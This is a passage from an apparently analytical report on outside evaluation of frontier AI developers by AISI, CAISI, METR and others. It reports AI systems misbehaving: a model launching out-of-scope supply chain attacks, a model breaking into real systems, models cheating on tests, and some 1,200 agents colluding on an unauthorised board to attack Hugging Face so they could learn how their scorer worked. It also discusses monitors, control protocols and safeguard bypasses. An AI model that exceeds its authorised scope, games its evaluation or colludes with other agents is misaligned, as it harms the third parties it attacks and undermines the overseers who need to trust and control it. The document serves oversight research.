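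An AI committee could work the same way. Permanent staff would read the whole safety case and repeat the most important tests. A panel of five would then decide whether the argument held. At most two members could come from developers, and none from the company under review. Outside members could include former safety engineers from aviation or nuclear power, who know how safety arguments fail even if they know less about AI. Members who owned shares in any frontier developer would have to sell them or step aside.

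The committee would need a contractual right to see records of failed tests and internal investigations, and to interview staff without their managers present. INPO had to argue for such records at Peach Bottom, months after the plant had shut down. The committee would also need direct access to the developer's board, in case the executives were the problem.

Each member could promise not to release a model until the panel had reported. The board could still overrule the panel, but it would have to publish its reasons. Competition law could be an obstacle, because it does not normally allow rivals to agree to hold back their products. Developers would probably need advance clearance from the authorities or a law that permits the arrangement. A law could also give the committee official standing, much as some American states have considered doing for private verifiers.

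Suspension would need to have consequences for a company that ignored the committee. INPO could rely on insurance because a nuclear plant can hardly operate without it, but an AI developer with enough money may be willing to go uninsured. If a law required developers to insure against serious harm, insurers could ask for the committee's findings and charge careless companies more.

INPO's confidentiality rules would need the most change. Suppose the panel found that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon by examining photographs of failed experiments, and that the developer's safety case had dealt only with written questions. The developer and any regulator should get the full details. Other developers should quickly get a warning to test photographs, without the first developer's trade secrets. The public should learn that the panel found a gap in the safety case's argument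 about biological weapons, and whether the developer closed it before release. The panel could leave the experiments and the successful prompts out of the public account.

The committee should also publish the name of any member that leaves or refuses to give it records. Otherwise a developer could keep mentioning its membership in public after it had stopped cooperating.

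## Government AI institutes without legal powers: Britain and the United States

A government can also employ the evaluators itself, so that no developer pays them and no competitor reads a developer's secrets. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Both test models before release if the developer agrees, but neither can stop a release.

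### Britain's sketches and templates

In August 2024, AISI announced a research programme on safety cases for models more capable than any that then existed. Developers could still rely on inability arguments to address the risk of losing human control, but nobody yet knew how to write a complete safety case for a model too capable for such arguments. AISI therefore set out to write sketches, each giving the argument and evidence that a developer might use for one safety method, with guesses where the research was missing.

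One example was a safety case for a control system, a set of restrictions and monitors that should contain a model even if it tries to misbehave. The main evidence would be that a red team had failed to break the system. AISI wanted such a sketch to state where the model would run, which controls it would face and what the red team could do, including whether it could refine an attack after each failure. These details would let a critic object, for example, that the red team had only one attempt at each attack when a real model might have thousands.

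A template is more general, and developers fill in the details of their own system. In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks, and in May 2025 it published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. It also began research on sketches with Apollo Research, Redwood Research, two frontier developers and others, and planned to look informally for weaknesses in sketches.

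AISI has since published far more tests of models than work on safety cases. Its posts up to late October 2026 include no review of a developer's complete safety case. If it started reviewing them, it would sometimes be checking arguments built on its own templates, and its staff might overlook anything the templates left out. It could reduce that risk by assigning reviewers who had not worked on the templates, just as nuclear operators have their safety cases reviewed by people who did not work on them.

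### Testing by agreement

Developers decide whether to give AISI early access. Its staff test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, how well the model's safeguards hold and whether it acts against its users' intentions. They publish some results, including a December 2025 report on trends across two years of testing. According to the announcement by Britain's technology department (DSIT), *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers took minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules, but several hours for a later generation. They still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested. An evaluator could use such results to question a developer's claim that its safeguards are robust, but the department stressed that the report was not meant to make policy recommendations.

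CAISI also works by voluntary agreement. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards or none, and experts from other parts of government can take part in the evaluations.

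The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. This matters for a claim that a model cannot help with a weapon, because a nonprofit without security clearance might not know which of the model's answers were dangerous. But outsiders cannot check a classified test. NIST's announcement gives the number of evaluations but not their results. CAISI has, however, published some work jointly with AISI, including tests of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024 and the Kimi K3 model in 2026.

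The tests can lead developers to fix security weaknesses. In 2025, CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Its staff first thought attackers could not use them, but found on further analysis that they could. A team with only a day or two might have stopped at the first conclusion. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits both institutes with helping to strengthen its safeguards.

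### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this was the first model it had placed at that level, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI wrote the policy, set the threshold and decided that the model had crossed it. AISI tested a version before release and published one set of results on 28 September, after the model was public.

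To test whether Astra would keep to the limits of a job, AISI gave it and two older OpenAI models a security test inside a simulation. The researchers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and counted how often each model completed a supply chain attack, meaning an attack on software that other people's systems rely on, against targets outside the test's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

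The researchers then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed parts of the simulation, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack outside them. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

AISI thought the main limitation was that a model may behave differently once it notices it is in a simulation. It concluded only that Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. It acknowledged that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block this behaviour, but thought monitoring and isolation from other systems might also be necessary.

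OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Part of the evidence was a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol. However, in a hacking exercise with the filters off, AISI found unauthorised attacks more than four times as often in Astra as in Sol. Both results could be right, because ordinary coding differs from such an exercise. A good safety case would state which tasks the claim covers. AISI could publish a conflicting result, but it could not make OpenAI narrow the claim.

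OpenAI was already monitoring for misaligned behaviour when it released Astra, and Help Net Security mentions no further change that OpenAI made because of AISI's results. OpenAI alone decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable, which safeguards to use and when to release the model.

OpenAI did reply to a later test. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in all 23 completed runs, while Sol had never succeeded. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error had given the models more initial access than the researchers intended. OpenAI answered that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released one had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. This is a fair point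 about what customers can do with the model, but it concerns the model's safeguards rather than its abilities. An evaluator would then need to test those safeguards, and GPT-6.2 Astra had already been on sale for two weeks.

### Whether developers act on the findings

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues studied how often developers respond to outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a real hazard under developers' own safety policies.

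The researchers then looked for responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for a significant risk. A response counted only if it was specific and proportionate to the problem, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to describe it publicly and attribute it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of these findings (86%). They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

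The 86% may include problems that developers fixed without crediting the evaluator. The study would have produced the same figure if developers had fixed 100 of the 179 problems but credited the evaluator for only 25. A company may have a good reason not to describe a fix, since the details can help attackers. The sample also leaves out anything an evaluator told a developer in private, which may be much of CAISI's work. Because the total combines the institutes with academics, who often test only public models, it does not show how developers treat AISI or CAISI in particular.

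A board or regulator cannot rely on fixes that nobody outside the company can confirm. Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, modelled on those for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. A developer could be required to answer each serious finding in writing by a set date, and the evaluator could then repeat the test. British nuclear operators already have a similar duty when they reject their safety committee's advice.

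### Who can withdraw access

Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

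British ministers lobbied against the policy and announced on 12 October that AISI would get early access again. When asked how long this would last, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). AISI therefore needs the goodwill of a foreign government as well as the developers. However, it published its unfavourable results on Astra while its access to new models was still in doubt, which is some evidence that it does not soften its findings to stay on good terms.

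Because the institutes are publicly funded, they don't risk losing a client, but they depend on ministers. Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and reports that the government allotted it £240 million in 2025. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, issued in December 2026, does not state AISI's share of this money. NIST's announcement gives no budget for CAISI.

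The prime minister, Andy Burnham, also asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks, so that the public could see the warning. Another minister could ask the institute to keep the next warning private.

AISI's expertise has limits too, and an evaluator that tests dangerous models needs a safety case for its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber test in 2026 in which AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. The researchers had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their filters, but had not told them explicitly how they could use the internet. According to OpenAI, AISI identified this lack of explicit instructions as a possible cause. AISI disclosed the incident and later changed its security arrangements.

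Either institute would also need more than access to the model to assess a developer's safety case, and an agreement to test models does not necessarily entitle it to the developer's internal records. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time.

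### An institute or a regulator

The institutes may be useful partly because they lack legal powers. Developers give them models without safeguards, and de Zoete says AISI talks to its industry partners every day. If AISI could fine developers for what it learned, they might send only what the law required, after their lawyers had reviewed it. INPO defended its confidentiality with a similar argument, although the managers at Peach Bottom were defensive even in private. A research institute can also publish a tentative result quickly, whereas a regulator that blocks a product may have to defend its evidence in court. If the same people tested a model and decided whether it could be released, they might be tempted to interpret the results to suit a decision they had already made.

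But developers have the strongest reason to withhold the models that most need testing, and an institute without legal powers cannot make them hand those models over. In his October speech, Narayan urged companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). In December the government was still offering companies only AISI's help with evaluation.

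The American government has shown that it can block a model, though not through CAISI. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* traces the order to an American company's warning that researchers had found a way round the safeguards. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after negotiations, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that it could do the same to another model. Export law let the government act within days, but it did not give Anthropic a safety standard to meet or require anyone to assess a safety case.

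Australia plans to separate assessment from enforcement. After an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website, ministers announced in November 2026 a new regulator to enforce safety rules for frontier AI. The country's AI Safety Institute would assess the models, and the regulator could penalise companies that refused independent checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not published a draft law, a starting date or thresholds for which models the law would cover. The Australian Computer Society has asked where the government will find people who can do the testing.

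This division looks better than either a purely advisory institute or a regulator without technical staff. The institute could keep its scientists and its informal contacts with developers, while the regulator made sure the institute received the model, the safety case and the records of failed tests. The FAA's trouble with the 737 MAX shows why the regulator would also need enough experts of its own to understand the institute's findings.

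The leading developers are American, which would still be a problem for Britain and Australia but not for CAISI. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but it could not stop the company from training the model in California or using it there.

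## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's access to the company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let outsiders read and criticise its safety arguments since 2025, although no regulator required it to. In early 2026, METR's reviewers worked mostly from documents, and Anthropic could block their reports. By October, six METR employees had laptops and office space at the company, and Anthropic had given up that right.

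### From sketches to Risk Reports

In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of an imaginary developer's safety cases for a future model that might be able to undermine the tests meant to show it was safe. In one sketch, the developer monitors the model's internal activity for patterns associated with deception or harmful plans, and ends any session in which the most worrying patterns appear. It checks this method by training other models to misbehave and confirming that the patterns appear when they do. It also doesn't use the patterns in training, so that the model can't learn to suppress them. Anthropic thought none of the sketches fully dealt with the risk, and said they were neither a commitment nor a plan.

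A year later, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered whether models already in use might act against their developer's wishes in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. It put the risk at very low but not fully negligible. Four people wrote the report, two others reviewed it internally and METR reviewed it externally. METR (2025) noted that much of the supporting evidence was in the public version. The report was practice for duties that Anthropic might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dealing with catastrophic risks.

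A new version of the policy in February 2026 made such documents mandatory and called them Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes eight numbered claims about misalignment alone, two of which are divided into smaller claims. It also contains a review by Claude, which is hardly independent because the argument is about Claude models.

A Risk Report estimates how large a risk is, but it doesn't have to show that the system is safe enough, as a safety case does. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic decides what to do about such a rating, and METR can dispute it but cannot stop a release.

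### How METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on sale for weeks by the time METR finished. Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the report on 11 February. The team could read five passages that Anthropic meant to keep from the public and a draft of the company's internal review. It asked more than two dozen questions in a shared chat channel and in comments on the draft. It also had results from METR's own tests of the model, but relied on Anthropic's answers for most other facts.

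Anthropic had considered eight ways in which the model might prepare a later catastrophe, such as hiding weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of future models or copying itself out of the company's control. It made four general claims against all of them:

- Its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous aims.
- Its tests had found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6.
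- Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such aims from the tests.
- The model was too limited in secret reasoning and long-term planning to do great harm under the company's safeguards.

METR agreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It agreed that five of the eight routes added little risk, and mostly agreed about the other three. It accepted three of the four general claims, though it thought the evidence for Opus 4.6's limits was thin. It was uncertain whether the model could have hidden dangerous aims.

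A model may behave better when it notices that it is being tested. Anthropic had argued that generating new scenarios for each test reduced this problem, but METR expected models to recognise those as artificial too. METR also knew of mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, so it was possible that they had missed worse. While measuring the models' capabilities, METR had found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

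METR softened some objections when it learned more. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power, but the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff had then checked those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest, so METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also admitted that one of its experiments had methodological problems. These had probably made the model look more capable than it was, which was mildly reassuring, but they also made METR slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in the other experiments.

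### What Anthropic changed and removed

METR sent its draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic revised the report by 3 March. METR then dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. The first significant criticism was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, as almost the only likely source of dangerous aims. METR thought that earlier stages of training could also produce them. The second was that Anthropic should have said clearly which capabilities a model would need to carry out sabotage, ideally in a testable form.

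METR listed the dropped criticisms in an appendix. Without it, readers would have seen only the remaining faults and could not have judged how much the review improved the report.

Other criticisms remained unresolved. METR wanted Anthropic to state that its conclusion held only if no other large AI developer used Claude at scale, because a company with weaker safeguards would give the model more chances to do harm. It also recommended increasing the monitoring coverage of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% to nearly 100%.

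Anthropic cut five passages from the public report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR had read all five and thought that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, though it thought Anthropic could safely have released part of one. Outsiders cannot judge a redaction without knowing what was removed, so an evaluator's comments on redactions are valuable even when it agrees with the developer. The only redaction in METR's own review was a vaguer wording of one minor point about how training had changed since the previous model.

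METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator who reports before release does not have that evidence. Nobody at Anthropic knew at the time that, during a security test in January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the internet.

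METR could not have learned of this incident by questioning Anthropic's staff, because they did not know about it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a search of about 141,000 test records found three similar incidents but missed this one. Staff found the missing records in August while collecting material to share with METR, so the prospect of an outside review helped to uncover the incident.

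### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do an AI researcher's job was a survey of 16 of its staff. The company asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. At first, three thought this was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five again, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

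In March METR wrote that all five had changed their answers, and worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. When METR later reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research, Anthropic's replies showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had therefore made the same mistake in March, presumably because it had relied on the company's summary. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assumes that Anthropic will correct the count. METR published it alongside an earlier version that criticised the report as it stood.

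Even with the right count, the survey could not show that the risk was very low. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. A heading in the survey also referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months, which may have encouraged people to give the expected answer. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing researchers altogether, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

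In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion, as did the absence of reports that the model had automated any important field. METR therefore considered the conclusion probably true, but Anthropic's argument had not met the requirement that a safety case establish its conclusion.

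### SecureBio and the weapons chapter

METR lacks expertise in chemical and biological weapons and did not review those parts of the February report. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a pilot review of them. In October, SecureBio was reviewing the equivalent chapter of the August report, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic admits in that chapter that its filters against help with such weapons had been off for 11 months, in 133 million chats involving contractors. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this serious lapse. A reviewer could now ask how the company checked those chats for dangerous requests, and why the gap lasted so long.

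SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its answers. There is good reason to check a report on biological weapons before publication, but a right to remove dangerous details would be enough. The right to refuse publication also lets Anthropic block findings that are merely embarrassing. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review, which gives SecureBio another reason to stay on good terms with the company.

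### The October 2026 arrangement

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). He also proposed bringing outside evaluators into the companies and committed Anthropic to stronger outside assessment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

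Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members can use internal systems roughly as much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. CNA reports that the team still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (how the company designs its models).

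Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrowly defined categories. UA.News lists the same three kinds as examples. METR can say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the material itself.

These terms are much better than the earlier ones. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review it had begun under the old terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

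Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The highest tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it so far.

Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is the commercial evaluator in the group. It is working with Anthropic on plans to test models, attack their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. CNA reports that every partnership except METR's is at an early stage, with less access and weaker publication rights. Accenture could supply far more people than a nonprofit can, but it promotes Anthropic's products to other companies. If Accenture needs Anthropic's approval to publish, a favourable report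 from it should carry little weight, because readers could not know whether Anthropic had blocked an unfavourable one.

### Four conditions and five dimensions

Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. Access and publication are also among the five dimensions of independence, along with appointment, money and staff. Anthropic is right to include expertise, which is not one of the five, because evaluators need it to find problems.

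Anthropic defines independence as evaluators holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. This covers financial ties and some staff ties. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses free computing from them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, according to Scripps News. This is a form of operational dependence, although METR may well be able to do without Anthropic's share. A ban on shareholdings also does not prevent friendships or hopes of a job, and both are more likely when evaluators work in the same office as the people they assess.

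Anthropic's conditions describe a suitable evaluator, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluator. CNA reports that experts have raised this as a concern about both Anthropic and OpenAI. The best reply is that METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic and has still received more access. That record is a good reason to trust the choice of METR, but it would not help the public judge a replacement without a similar record.

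### The dispute over publication

The terms followed a difficult negotiation. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Another said the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and important evidence about risk. For example, knowing how much computing power a company uses for training helps an evaluator predict how fast its models will improve, but competitors also want that information.

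On 14 October METR proposed its own terms, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's announcement clearly meets the request about redactions. It also encourages staff to talk to METR, but this is weaker than guaranteeing private interviews, because an employee with a complaint may not want a manager to know about the conversation. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise that its report will "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations" of its work.

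Developers also have reason to ask how well evaluators protect secrets. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In the first, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. Later, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. Having evaluators work on Anthropic's equipment should reduce this danger, but it also makes them more dependent on the company.

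METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It drew on staff interviews and internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI itself was responsible for much of the increase. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

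The October terms did not cover those redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the work had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and say whether the findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Narrower categories for redaction should leave more evidence in later reports, unless Anthropic can use one of those categories to protect its research methods in general.

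Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other AI developers move faster. This may be a genuine safety concern, because faster competitors would leave less time to deal with the risks. A company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons, and readers cannot tell how much each reason contributed. METR wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have been able to help if they had seen it.

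Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had made a more general objection in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement, and that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because they do not make standardised claims that evidence could clearly confirm or refute. Anthropic's answer is that some information would help malicious people or competitors, so a trusted evaluator should read it and report to everyone else. That is convincing for instructions on making a weapon, but less so for evidence about the speed of research, where the public has to rely on METR's reading of facts that METR itself found ambiguous.

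METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic that day about the company's own rules. Anthropic sets an early warning threshold for risks from automated AI research, which it had updated since the previous Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An outside opinion is especially useful when a developer both writes a threshold and decides whether its models have crossed it. METR gave its opinion in the month when Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public for the first time, which suggests that METR was not trying to please the company. But by then nearly four months had passed since 15 July, and METR had already tested a newer model, Opus 5.5.

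### Six people, and a voluntary agreement

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and thought something would go unreviewed. He still preferred the arrangement to having none, and wanted Anthropic to admit more evaluators as its models became more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic, and hoped every company building frontier models would do the same.

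After finding the fourth security incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records and picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Six evaluators who each read 100 of those a day would need about 42 years to finish, so any evaluator will have to take samples or use AI to do some of the reading. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR recommended using several different models for important checks, because a single model could miss a problem or cover for another copy of itself.

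A small team can still find a lot if it picks the right places to look. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. But such a result provides little evidence about the systems the employee did not attack.

Anthropic can also end the arrangement. Withdrawing would be embarrassing, because the company has publicly promised outside assessment and signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement among AI companies. But a company with very bad news to hide might prefer that embarrassment to disclosure. Anthropic has also changed its voluntary commitments before. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment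 to slow down or stop if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risk.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners regulators place permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work fairly well, because both groups see decisions as people make them, can ask follow-up questions and handle information that the company would not publish. An evaluator who is there when staff discuss a failed test is more likely to hear about it than one who receives a finished report weeks later.

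The comparison with bank examiners fits much less well when it comes to power. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, because they work for a regulator with a legal right to inspect it. Krell also pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. METR does have one advantage, in that it can publish its findings, whereas bank regulators normally keep examiners' findings confidential.

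Suppose a METR evaluator found that Anthropic was about to give a model access to sensitive systems without working monitors. The evaluator could warn Anthropic's managers. If they ignored the warning, METR could publish a report after Anthropic had reviewed it for material to redact. A bank examiner who found an equally urgent problem could go to the regulator, which could order the bank to stop.

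## OpenAI's safety cases for training and its four outside assessors

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. In September it proposed that developers should have to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it. In November it announced agreements under which four outside organisations would examine some of the evidence.

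### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. OpenAI did not pay for the work, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, apparently to find out how the program that scored their test worked.

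The Decoder reports that METR had already said an outside investigation should establish which safeguards were active and whether the agents had deceived people or colluded. METR also wanted investigators to look for the training runs that had encouraged the misbehaviour, and to judge whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the causes. It acknowledged that all this could take weeks or months, so six days allowed only the narrower investigation that METR said could supply the basic facts sooner.

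The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into other systems for two months. Greenblatt also gives the scope OpenAI set as 7 to 13 July, but the version of the report on Redwood's website gives 26 June to 13 July. Under either scope, the investigators did not cover most of the two months.

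OpenAI published its own 38-page report alongside METR's 91-page report. OpenAI's report covered the whole two months in less depth and added plans for better security. Readers could therefore compare two accounts of the attack, but they had only OpenAI's account of most of the earlier weeks. Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from the redactions they pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not give the same assurance about records outside the scope of their review.

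According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so even the records they did see were unreliable. The investigators also had help with the analysis from AI models similar to those behind the attack. Wijk told the newspaper that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. An evaluator who uses a developer's models, or similar ones, to help read the developer's records may miss what those models tend to miss.

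The investigators took no fee, so they did not have to worry about losing one. But OpenAI still decided whom to admit, how long to give them access and which events they could examine.

### What a safety case for training must establish

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes structured safety documentation for every frontier run of reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models develop complex new behaviour as they become more capable.

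*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, says the documentation should cover alignment, containment and monitoring. In effect, the developer must support three claims before a training run starts or continues.

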